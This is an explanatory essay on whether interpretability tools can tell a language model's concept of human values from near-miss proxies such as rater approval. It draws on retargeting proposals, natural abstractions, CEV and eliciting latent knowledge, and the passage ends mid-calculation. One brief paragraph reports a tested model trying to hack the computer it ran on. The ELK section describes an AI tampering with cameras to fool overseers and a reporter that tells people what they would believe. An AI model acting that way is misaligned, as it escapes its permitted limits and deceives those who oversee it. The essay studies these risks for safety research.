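# Telling a model's concept of human values apart from near-miss proxies

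## The question, and the tools used to answer it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained network. Large language models learn from human writing, much of which is about what people want, fear and look after, so a model may well have an internal representation of human values. It may also represent similar concepts that almost always agree with human values, such as what people say they value, what graders approve of, or what a text treats as good. A researcher looking for human values inside a model can find one of these concepts instead and not notice. This matters for AI safety because some proposals for controlling advanced AI depend on finding the right concept.

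### One act, four verdicts

Suppose the staff of a care home sedate the residents every evening. The residents wrote on a form that they want quiet evenings. Inspectors give quiet homes high scores, and the home's brochure praises its peaceful nights. But the residents care about being awake for their families' evening visits. The table gives the verdict on the sedation under each concept, alongside two more invented cases.

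| Concept | Staff sedate care-home residents every evening | A plumber replaces a leaking pipe inside a wall and leaves the plaster rough | Workers stop a production line to free a trapped colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued | Against: residents want to be awake for their families | For: the household wants a dry, safe house | For: the workers want their colleague alive |
| Stated | For: residents asked for quiet evenings | For: the household asked for an end to the leak | For: the workers say safety comes first |
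| Approved | For: inspectors score quiet homes highly | Against: the grader sees only a photograph of the plaster | For: safety inspectors score the stop highly |
| Presented as good | For: the brochure praises peaceful nights | For: the local paper praises the plumber | Against: the narrator, who owns the factory, sneers at the delay |

This report's working definition of human values is what people care about for its own sake and would still want if they knew the relevant facts. The condition about facts matters in the care home example, where residents who asked for quiet may not have known that staff would use sedatives to produce it, or that they would lose their visits. Stated values are what people say they value, in surveys, speeches or conversation. Rater approval is what the people or models that grade outputs would score highly, given what they can see; the plumber loses marks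 because the grader cannot see the pipe. A text presents something as good when its wording, tone or narrator treats it as good, regardless of what anyone outside the text thinks.

Stated values, rater approval and presentation as good are near-miss proxies for human values, meaning that each agrees with human values in almost all ordinary cases but differs in some. In most care homes a quiet evening harms nobody, and all four verdicts agree. A measurement can therefore look accurate while tracking the wrong concept. The care home example separates human values from the proxies, but not the proxies from one another. Adding the plumber and factory examples separates all four, since no two rows of the full table match. Cases like these, in which two usually correlated properties vary independently, are called crossed examples.

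A fifth concept, model preference, is what the model, or the character it is playing, tends to choose. It has no row because its entries would depend on which model is running. A model playing a cost-cutting manager might recommend sedation every time, even while its internal state still contained the information that the residents want to be awake. Another model might recommend against sedation because it was trained to be cautious about drugs, and not because of the families.

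### Why a near miss matters

The most direct proposal that depends on finding the right concept is "retarget the search", which John Wentworth (2022) offered as a baseline for alignment research in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It assumes that an advanced AI ends up with an internal concept of human values, or of some other suitable target such as what its user intends. It also assumes that the AI develops a general-purpose search process, a part of the network that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it receives. If both assumptions hold, developers would find the concept and the search process, then connect them so that the concept becomes the system's goal.

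Wentworth thought the target would probably have to be written out in the AI's internal vocabulary rather than found there ready-made, and guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express that way than "human values". The most serious weakness Wentworth acknowledged was that a superintelligence aimed at a slightly wrong target would mean "game over". In the care-home case, a search aimed at any of the three proxies would keep the residents sedated, and would get better at it as the system grew more capable.

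One commenter on the post doubted that the AI systems of concern will contain such a search, since specialised shortcuts need far less computation. Wentworth replied that people take on almost any job someone gives them, so they must have something of the kind. Whichever of them is right about the search, the problem of identifying the concept remains. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) lists the need for tools that can robustly identify the target among the plan's main difficulties, and adds that the relevant concepts could exist and still be very fuzzy. Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) still includes retargeting, in which researchers look through an AI's internal concepts for a good target and point the search at it.

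Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, proposed a related plan in 2023. Byrnes assumes a system with a model of the world and a value function that scores each thought or plan according to the concepts in it. If "moon" had a high score, a moon poster would score well too, partly for the moon and partly for being a poster, and a plot to blow up the moon would score badly. Developers would let the system learn about the world from human language and video, find the activity that corresponds to "human flourishing", and edit the value function so that this activity scores very highly. Byrnes thinks the result might be good but does not claim to know.

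Byrnes then raises an objection. If developers find the concept by playing videos and noting which neurons fire when somebody says "human flourishing", those neurons might stand for a person saying the words, or for a person saying the words in a video, rather than for human flourishing. Byrnes grants that this could go wrong, and replies that developers would need to do further work to confirm what the neurons represent. Most of this would be interpretability work, studying when the neurons are active and what they connect to. The plan depends on this checking, and Byrnes does not say how to do it.

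Byrnes chose "human flourishing" over a target such as "I am being helpful and accepting correction" partly because an AI can learn the idea of human flourishing by watching other people. To locate the AI's idea of its own sincere helpfulness, developers would have to catch it being sincerely helpful, and it might behave the same way when only pretending. This difficulty bears on model preference.

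A later essay, Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), makes the separation between beliefs and desires explicit. Byrnes argues that in a brain the two are in different places and learn in different ways, so a reward that depends on a belief need not corrupt the belief. Byrnes calls this a huge disanalogy with language models. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a language model keeps its picture of what people value separate from whatever drives its own choices. Developers cannot safely use a reading of the model's internal state as a training signal either, because the training would also favour internal states that the reading misses.

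### The tools

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector in turn. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation" for the vector at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so researchers can treat the vector at any point as a sum of contributions.

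A direction is a vector in the same space as a network's activations, and researchers use how far an activation lies along it to measure the strength of a concept. This assumes that the network stores the concept linearly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports good support for the idea that networks store some concepts linearly, but also counterexamples to the idea that they store all concepts this way.

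A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from a model's activations. It is usually linear, which means it consists of a single direction *w* and scores an activation *h* as *w·h*. Someone must first label the training texts, which for human values means deciding what the people in each text really care about.

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see how the output changes. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) replaces the activation *h* with *h + c‖h‖w*, where *w* is the direction, scaled to length one, and *c* sets the steering strength.

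In ablation, a researcher removes part of a model's internal activity and checks what the model does worse. The researcher can set a component to zero, or subtract from each activation the part that lies along a given direction.

Activation patching overwrites activations in one run of a model with ones saved from an earlier run on a different input (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to produce the difference between the two answers.

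A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features *f* from a large learned dictionary: *h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …*, where nearly all of the *a*'s are zero. Training an SAE requires no labels, so it can find concepts nobody thought to look for. Researchers name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them. The approximation loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which inserting an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4 made it predict text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

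### Present, used, and correctly named

An experiment with these tools can support any of three conclusions: that information about a concept is present in the activations, that the model uses the information, or that the concept is the one the researchers named. Researchers easily mistake evidence for one of these conclusions for evidence for another.

A probe that works on new texts shows little more than that the information is present. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) points out that under some conditions a probe can beat chance even on noise that is useless to the model. The paper instead deletes a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations and measures how much the model's predictions worsen. In these tests, high probe accuracy did not guarantee that the model relied on the property.

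To show that a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and compare the effect with a control, because almost any interference disturbs a network somewhat. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) compares three runs of the model on each sentence: one with an SAE in place and nothing changed, one with the suspected violation features set to zero, and one with an equal number of random features set to zero. The suspected features pass only if removing them shifts the model's judgement of rule-breaking sentences more than removing the random ones does, and leaves its judgement of well-formed sentences roughly unchanged. The same design would work for the care home example, where removing a candidate direction for human values should change the model's advice about the sedation but not its advice about train times.

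Even with a control, suppressing a property gives better evidence that a model does not need it than that it does. According to *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), if a model does its task just as well with the property suppressed, it did not need the property, but worse performance does not show that the property was important. One likely reason is that suppression can remove other things too.

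Showing that a model uses a feature also does not establish what it uses the feature for. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far* (2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model. When the model tried to hack the computer it was running on, SAE features for security risks and unsafe code were active. Blocking these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". Similarly, a feature that is active while a model advises sedation could be part of its reasoning against sedation.

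The best direction for reading a concept is usually not the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, and compared directions at an equal side effect on unrelated text, so that no direction scored better just because it was applied more strongly. The best reading and steering directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Let *Δμ* be the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. Steering worked best close to *Δμ*. A good probe corrects *Δμ* for how much activations vary within each group, which gives *Σ⁻¹Δμ*, where *Σ* is the covariance matrix that records this variation. Suppose two coordinates vary independently and each rise by 1 when the concept is present, but the first has four times the variance of the second within each group. The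 probe then gives the second coordinate four times the weight, while *Δμ* moves both equally. So if steering with a values probe has little effect, the model may still use the concept along another direction. The experiment did not include human values, but the arithmetic is not specific to truthfulness or sentiment.

The remaining question is whether a direction has been named correctly, which is hard to establish when a near-miss proxy would give the same results. Suppose a direction predicts "valued" labels on ordinary texts, and removing it changes the model's advice on ordinary cases. A direction for rater approval would pass both tests, because approval and human values agree on ordinary cases. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* says that a probe shows the activations contain some property correlated with the intended one, but can't identify which property it is. With SAE features, researchers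 find the feature first and name it afterwards, but the name can still be wrong. *The Story So Far* describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that also activated on vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. The same essay suggests that one word may correspond to several directions in a model, more so for ethical terms than for a word like "cat".

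Better data helps, up to a point. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) gives a method for carefully defining a concept and building datasets in which accidental patterns don't reveal the label, but acknowledges that subtle patterns still may. Sharkey and colleagues note that probing can only find concepts that researchers have defined precisely enough to make good data for. Human values are an awkward case because stated values and presentation can often be identified from the text, whereas the "valued" row of the table depends on facts about the residents that the text may leave out.

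A model can have the right concept and misapply it, so a wrong answer on a crossed example is not enough to show that it is using a proxy. The philosopher Harding, whose criteria *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, requires that a genuine representation could in principle be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* drops that requirement, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The possibility of error matters here with or without the requirement. If a candidate direction favours the sedation, the model may be tracking the brochure's tone, or it may be tracking human values but failing to account for the families' visits at seven. Two separate edits to the text would help to distinguish these cases. One would add a sentence about the visits and leave the brochure unchanged, and the other would rewrite the brochure in a flat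 tone and leave the visits unchanged. A direction for human values should respond to the added sentence but not to the change in tone.

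## Whether a model has a single concept of human values

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that in 2019 leading AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun, debated whether AI could ever understand human values. Wentworth argued in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that a network trained only to make predictions would probably form a concept of human values without being taught one. A probe can detect this concept in a language model only if the model has formed it, so if Wentworth is wrong, a probe that seems to detect human values is detecting something else.

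### Why prediction might produce the concept

Wentworth starts with an imaginary model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict anything they do, so in one sense it contains everything about their values. But it has no simple "embedding" of those values, meaning a simple rule for picking them out from the molecules. So even if a model predicts people well, we may not be able to find a concept of human values in it.

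The same goes for trees, but many image networks do have a simple embedding of "tree", such as a single neuron or direction. Wentworth's explanation is that real networks cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarise, and the information worth keeping is whatever matters at a distance. The exact position of a cell in a tree, for example, makes no predictable difference to anything across the field. A "natural abstraction" is a concept that summarises all the information relevant far away, without depending much on what counts as far away. *The Plan − 2025 Update* gives the example of gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty until only the total energy, the number of particles and the volume help to predict what the gas will do, whether the predictor is a person, an alien or a superintelligence.

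Wentworth treats human values as a property of humans, much as a branching pattern is a property of trees. He expects "human" to be a natural abstraction, and expects the information in it to divide roughly into parts, one of which is values. He argues that the concept of human values could be simple even if evolution assembled those values haphazardly, from whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, because trees are also a mess inside and "tree" is still a simple concept. *Alignment By Default* puts the chance that a broad class of predictive systems would have a simple embedding of human values at about 70%. The largest source of doubt was how to treat properties of natural abstractions, which is the step from humans to their values.

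Wentworth and David Lorell later made part of this precise in *Natural Latents* (2025). Take two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*, and a variable *Λ* that summarises what they share. *Λ* is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- Mediation: *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)*. Once *Λ* is known, neither part gives any further information about the other.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out *Λ*.

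In the gas example, *X₁* and *X₂* could be two regions of the box and *Λ* the temperature. The paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient to guarantee that one agent can translate the concept into another's terms.

Values can fail the redundancy condition. Let *X₁* be what a care-home resident says at breakfast, and *X₂* be how the resident behaves when a daughter visits. If the resident asks only for peace and quiet but is delighted by the visit, the breakfast conversation was not enough to work out what the resident values. The guarantee then does not apply to this choice of parts, although it might still hold for larger ones, such as two separate years of the resident's life. The theory therefore guarantees least in cases where stated values and human values differ.

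The theory also does not predict that a network will store a natural abstraction as a direction, which a linear probe has to assume. *The Plan* says that natural latents reveal a lot about which information a system must pass around, but much less about how the system represents it. It calls the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open".

### Whether separate networks form the same concepts

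If natural abstractions come from the world, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes it, makes the related prediction that networks' representations become more similar as the networks grow, suggesting that they are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first looked. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of representations are identical apart from rotation and scale. Untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612, so a high score can come from a shared architecture without any learning. The paper concludes that models share a representation of their inputs but use it differently. Agreement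 about which items are closest to each other has held up better. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks still tend to agree on this.

Agreement between networks about which concepts are neighbours helps little in telling human values from near-miss proxies, which are by definition close neighbours of those values. Two networks could both place "valued" beside "approved", and so agree perfectly, without either separating the two. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues more generally that similar internal structures do not determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to two different things, something has to determine whether it stands for one of them or for "either". A direction that is active whenever people value something or say they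 do could stand for the values, the statements, or both.

### Whether later training would select it

A system can contain a concept of human values without acting on it. The second half of *Alignment By Default* asks whether further training on data about what people want would connect the system's behaviour to that concept. All such data is a proxy for what people value. Care home ratings, for instance, come from inspectors and don't directly measure what residents value.

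Wentworth hopes that the data will be too poor to show the difference. Suppose that what residents value matches 95% of the inspectors' ratings, while a detailed model of the inspectors matches 99%. Over 20 ratings, the two would make about 1 and 0.2 mistakes, a difference too small to favour either. The system could then settle on the concept of human values it already has, because that concept is simple and fits well enough. Over 1,000 ratings, they would make 50 and 10 mistakes, and training would favour the model of the inspectors. Random errors in the ratings have much the same effect as having fewer ratings. So the data must be good enough for the system to identify human values but too noisy for it to learn how people collected the data. Wentworth says that it may be impossible to meet both conditions.

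Wentworth put the chance of success at 10–20% given a simple embedding. Multiplying by the 70% chance of a simple embedding gives 7–14%, consistent with the post's overall figure of about 10%. Wentworth expected the main failure to come from developers keeping whichever systems seemed to work, which would select for systems that look right.

A commenter on the post explained why the odds are so low. Besides a concept of human values, a system that is very good at prediction will have concepts of what people say about values, probably a separate one for each of several groups. If the training data comes from what people say, one of these will probably fit the data better than the concept of human values does, and each additional group makes that more likely. Wentworth agreed and said this was basically where the 10–20% came from. The commenter also suggested temporarily removing the concepts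 of what people say, which might be easier to identify, so that training would settle on human values instead. The commenter did not expect this to work, but researchers could try it as an ablation experiment.

Probes are also trained on labels that people supply, so they also learn whatever fits those labels best. Another reviewer of the post wrote that the first stage helps because researchers need far fewer labels to find human values if those values are simple to express using what a network has already learned. The reviewer added that researchers would still need some labels, and some assumption connecting those labels to the values. Collecting more labels from the same people does not test that assumption.

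### Concepts that may need a human mind

Wentworth later said that almost everyone who discussed the post had missed the distinction between human values and their inputs. Wentworth is fairly confident that the *inputs* are natural abstractions, since people care about trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields or random sets of atoms. Wentworth is much less confident about human values themselves, which vary across cultures far more than the concept of a tree does. This weakens the original argument considerably, because a network could have clear concepts of daughters, visits and sleep without a single concept that marks which of them a resident values.

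One commenter on *The Plan* goes further and argues that concepts such as love and humour may be natural for humans but not for AI, because they depend on how a human mind works. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that AI will probably keep human-like concepts of things people perceive, such as dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to identify a dog than by the features people use. AI may be less likely to share concepts that exist only because people had a purpose for them, such as the chess pawn, which nobody would think of without first wanting to play a game.

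But a network trained on records of chess games would need a concept of a pawn to predict the moves, and language models learn from text that people wrote. In a later discussion with Wentworth, one participant compared human values to the shape of a human body. All aliens would think of a sphere, but most would never think of the exact shape of a human body on their own. Any alien that dealt with people regularly would soon have a shorthand for that shape. *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) supports this reply by locating human values mainly in webs of associations between words, which a language model is well suited to learn. A commenter doubted that words matter so much, since people easily value one meaning of a word and not another.

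The reply is convincing for ordinary uses of a concept but less so for new situations, because the commenter on *The Plan* also argued that how people's values develop as they learn and reflect depends on the kind of mind they have. A model could use "love" just as people do in everything they have written, but extend it differently to a case nobody has written about. Its concept would then be a near-miss proxy that tests built from existing text would not reveal.

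### Values spread through a mind

Some writers doubt that values are separate items. *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) proposes that any value runs "across the grain of the mind", touching everything rather than being one mental element among others. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), grants that people represent how good actions and outcomes are, but argues that they also hold values in how they divide up the possibilities they consider. For example, a nurse who thinks of evenings as "family here" or "no family" already shows some care for family visits before judging any evening good or bad, and that division would remain if the judgements were removed.

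Another commenter on *The Plan* applies this to AI, arguing that a mind's values are a mess of habits, principles and drives, so no small edit could replace them with something precise. This is a serious objection to retargeting the search, because that method needs a place in the system to put the new goal.

The objection that values may be diffuse applies less to a model's concept of human values than to the model's own preferences. Values could be spread throughout the mind that holds them while another mind's knowledge of them is compact, just as a biologist's concept of a tree is far simpler than a tree. A language model's own preferences could likewise be diffuse while it represents what the residents want along a single direction.

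### What kind of thing values are

*Alignment By Default* concedes that "we don't even know the type signature of the thing we're looking for". A function's type signature specifies the kinds of input it takes and output it returns. Human values might give every outcome a score, only rank pairs of options, or take a person as well as an outcome as input. Wentworth was unsure that researchers would recognise the embedding even if they were looking at it. An interpretability researcher has to know what to look for, though training can use a concept that nobody recognises.

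Wentworth and Lorell have since tried to say what values are. *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024) starts from the common remark "I thought I wanted it until I tried it." This suggests that people have beliefs about their own values and can get them wrong. Wentworth and Lorell propose that the brain's reward signals are evidence about those values. In their example, someone eats escamoles for the first time, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. The person then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, feels disgusted and lowers their estimate of how good they are. On learning that escamoles are healthy, they raise the estimate again through ordinary reasoning, without any new reward. Finally, they reflect that having insects in their mouth would disgust them whatever they valued, so they partly discount the disgust.

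*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024) adds a test for whether these beliefs are about anything. A person's values are real to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes that person's reward signals. According to the paper, the test can fail, and a sceptic about values would then be right. One commenter raised the case of rats that dislike salt until they are starved of it. Either the rats' values change, or they valued a balanced body all along. Wentworth replied that the right answer is whichever describes the rewards more compactly.

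Byrnes objects that people draw the line between their own values and outside interference partly according to how they like to see themselves. One drug user says "I love this" and another says the drug has hijacked their rewards. Byrnes attributes the difference to whether each likes the thought of being someone who pursues the drug. Wentworth's *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025) roughly equates values with the yearning people feel when they imagine something, and Byrnes replied that "desires" would be the better word. Another commenter feels no yearning to take groceries to a sick friend, but still counts helping sick friends as a value. In *The ambiguity of “human values” is a feature, not a bug* (2025), Wentworth calls Byrnes's arguments "pretty compelling" and describes "human values" as a placeholder for something not yet understood.

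On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the main evidence about human values is reward signals, which do not appear in a language model's training text. But the text does contain many examples of people regretting what they asked for, and a model can predict regret more easily if it represents what someone asked for separately from what they turned out to care about. This is a reason to expect two concepts, though not proof that a model has both.

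### Four candidate targets

Researchers who want to find human values in a network must first define them. Suppose a resident asks for an evening tablet, thinking it is a vitamin. It is actually a sedative, and the resident will sleep through a daughter's visit. The table lists four candidate targets and, for each, one edit to the story that should change a reading of that target and one that should not.

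| Target | What it means | Should change the reading | Should not change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present desire | What the resident wants now | The resident goes off tablets | The narrator tells the reader, but not the resident, that the tablet is a sedative |
| Wellbeing | How well the resident's life goes for the resident | The tablet turns out to damage the heart | The resident comes to like the tablet, with the same effects |
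| Informed preference | What the resident would want, knowing the relevant facts | The narrator tells the reader, but not the resident, that the tablet is a sedative | The text adds a fact that would not matter to the resident |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer | An argument appears that would persuade most people on reflection | A poll shows a passing change in opinion |

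Of these, present desires are the easiest to label but the hardest to defend as a target. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the common assumption that preferences adequately represent human values. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that preferences mix values with other signals, such as addiction. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that humanity's moral record makes human preferences a dangerous target, but that it is not obvious what should replace them.

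Wellbeing is close to the "human flourishing" in Byrnes's plan. The table's test assumes that wellbeing is more than getting what one wants, which some philosophers deny. Philosophers also disagree about whether a person's former values count. Suppose a resident with dementia used to insist on being awake for family, but no longer recognises them. Two researchers could label this case differently without either misreading the text, and would then train different probes.

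The working definition of human values is a form of informed preference, because it includes a condition about knowing the relevant facts. Its weak point is the word "relevant". *Full-Stack Alignment* notes that every method of correcting preferences for bias or addiction relies on outside judgements about what is good for people, so a direction for informed preference would also reflect somebody's view of which facts and states of mind should count. Even so, this target has the clearest test, since the narrator's aside about the sedative should reverse the reading for informed preference but not change the reading for present desire.

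Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help, because he would choose box B if he knew. CEV extends this idea to what people would want if they knew everything they might learn, had more time and ability to think, were the people they wish they were, and had developed together. It acts only where these wishes agree.

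A model that has read about CEV surely has a concept of the phrase, but it may not know what CEV would recommend. In a comment on *Alignment By Default*, Byrnes wrote about being unable to recognise a similar ideal, human values as a perfect philosopher would understand them after long reflection, even if shown ten examples. If people cannot recognise the ideal, they cannot label training data for a probe. Yudkowsky wrote in a 2004 mailing-list post that the collective volition is the function that makes the decisions, not an external thing for an AI to satisfy. On that view, researchers should look for a process in the model that takes in new facts and arguments and revises its verdicts as people would, rather than for a stored item. They could test for this process by giving a model trained only on older text the arguments that later changed people's minds.

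### Disagreement and unsettled values

*Don't use the phrase "human values"* (2025) objects that the phrase hides whose values are meant: the speaker's, one other person's, most people's, or the values people would have after reflection. Wentworth's *What is the alignment problem* (2025) considers only one person's values and sets aside the question of how to combine many people's values.

A model could have a single concept of human values even though people value different things, just as it can have one concept of height that it applies to people of different heights. The concept would take a person and an outcome as its inputs. Suppose one resident wants to be awake for visits and another would rather sleep. A reading of what each values should oppose sedation for the first and favour it for the second, even when both appear in the same paragraph. A direction that gives sedation the same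 score for both residents has captured something else, perhaps a social norm. Averaging training labels across people can hide this difference, because it removes the disagreement a probe would need to learn from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) says that current methods treat people's preferences as uniform and unchanging.

Even if a network contains every individual's values, it might not contain an agreed combination of them. CEV weighs the strength of a wish as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, settled preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. It also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values never converge among the proposal's main problems, and notes that Yudkowsky considered the original CEV text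 obsolete almost as soon as it appeared. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would avoid combining values, and would instead align each AI system with standards for its social role that the people affected have negotiated. Researchers would then look for a concept of what a good care assistant does, rather than a concept of what residents value.

One person's values can also be unsettled. Yudkowsky calls it "muddle" when someone would not want a banana if they got one, but would complain if they did not. If people's wishes are too uncertain, Yudkowsky's proposed AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts down. A linear probe cannot leave the question open, because its output, *w·h*, is always a number. If a resident would complain about being woken for a visit and also about sleeping through it, a good probe's score should be near zero or vary with small changes in wording. A strong, steady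 score would suggest that the probe is responding to something else in the text, such as the brochure's praise of quiet evenings.

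## Why an accurate probe may have found the wrong concept

A probe trained to detect what people value can be right about nearly every ordinary text while detecting a near-miss proxy instead. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation, describes the general form of this problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a model to report what it internally represents, including things its trainers cannot check.

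### The diamond in the vault

In the main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. A predictor uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI considers many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a robber, while another might let the robber leave a fake diamond or tamper with the camera, and the footage could look the same either way.

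If the predictor correctly predicts that a tampered camera will show a diamond, its internal state must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a second output, the "reporter", that uses this internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on simple scenarios where people can tell what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones.

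Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms, so it reports the diamond missing whenever the predictor represents it as missing. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from watching the predicted footage. Both give the same answers wherever people judge correctly, so the training loss doesn't favor either one. Once the system finds a form of tampering that people cannot see, the direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe.

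When a human simulator and a direct translator would otherwise fit the labels equally well, consistent mistakes in the labels make the simulator fit better. It can copy those mistakes, while the translator's correct answers count as errors. As with the care-home inspectors' ratings, collecting more labels from the same people only increases the simulator's advantage.

Christiano and colleagues consider such errors less fundamental than the tie itself. If training already favoured the direct translator, it could still work with a few bad labels. For example, a reporter that needs only 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. They also suggest penalising an answer only when a person is confident another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong.

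They then look for labels that would favour the direct translator. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label what really happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws and an observer thinks to check only three others, a reporter that simulates the observer will get the case wrong. A reporter that simulates a person checking all hundred flaws will get it right, but will still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows. AI assistants could teach the operator more physics. Even so, training a network might discover some facts with far less computation than any process people can follow, and the operator would still not know those facts.

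Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposed solutions and gives counterexamples to the main families. One family uses pairs of situations that produce identical footage, although the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator gives the same answer for both, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, making its answers vary without tracking the diamond. Such counterexamples show that training could favor a bad reporter, but they don't establish that it usually would.

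### From the diamond to human values

A values probe is a very simple reporter. If raters supply its labels, the probe equivalent to the direct translator reads what the model represents people as valuing, and the probe equivalent to the human simulator reads rater approval, meaning what a rater would conclude. Inspectors who see only a quiet care home will label the sedation as good. Each such label lowers the measured accuracy of a probe for human values and raises that of a probe for approval.

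Consistent mistakes that follow a simple rule, such as "quiet homes are good homes", matter most because they are easy to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) notes that models trained on imperfect feedback often correct some of its errors, but tend to copy an error that follows a simple rule, such as rewarding agreement with the user.

What a resident values is also often less clear than whether the diamond is in the room. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to questions with unambiguous answers, like the one about the diamond. They suggest that honest answers to factual questions may be enough, because people could use them to judge the outcome for themselves. In the care home, if the model's answers disclosed the sedatives, residents and inspectors could reconsider, and no one would have to find a concept of human values inside the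 model.

Experiments so far have gone better than the worst case. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model given a Bob prompt accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A probe trained on Alice's prompts could learn either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, since the two are the same on those prompts.

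Mallen and colleagues then tested the probes on Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth. When they trained it only on easy questions and tested it on hard ones, it recovered 75%. This is good evidence that a model can keep the correct answer separate from the one it is about to output. However, the labels on Alice's prompts were all correct, so there were no mistakes for a human simulator to copy.

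### A probe that mixes two concepts

A small calculation shows how a probe can go wrong even with perfect labels. Let *v* be +1 if the people in a text value an outcome and −1 if they do not, and let *r* be +1 or −1 according to whether a rater would approve. Both signs are equally common, and *v* and *r* agree in 95% of cases, which makes their correlation 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Suppose the model stores the two concepts along perpendicular directions *u* and *w*, each of length one, and stores approval twice as strongly:

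*h = v·u + 2r·w + noise*

When *v* is +1, *r* averages 0.9, so the average activation is *u + 1.8w*. When *v* is −1, the average activation is −(*u + 1.8w*). Half the difference between these averages is therefore *u + 1.8w*. This direction gives more weight to approval than to values, even though every label correctly recorded what people value.

Without noise, the probe's score is *v + 3.6r*. An ordinary good outcome scores 4.6. The plumber's repair, which the household values but the grader marks down, scores 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the probe classifies it as bad. The sedation scores +2.6, so the probe classifies it as good. The probe is about 95% accurate but gets almost every crossed case wrong.

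A more careful probe also corrects for how much activations vary within each class. Let *s²* be the noise variance in every direction. Among cases with the same *v*, activations vary along *u* only by *s²*. Along *w* they vary by *0.76 + s²*, because *r* sometimes disagrees with *v* and *4 × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.76*. Dividing each part of the mean difference by the matching variance gives:

*(1/s²)·u + (1.8/(0.76 + s²))·w*

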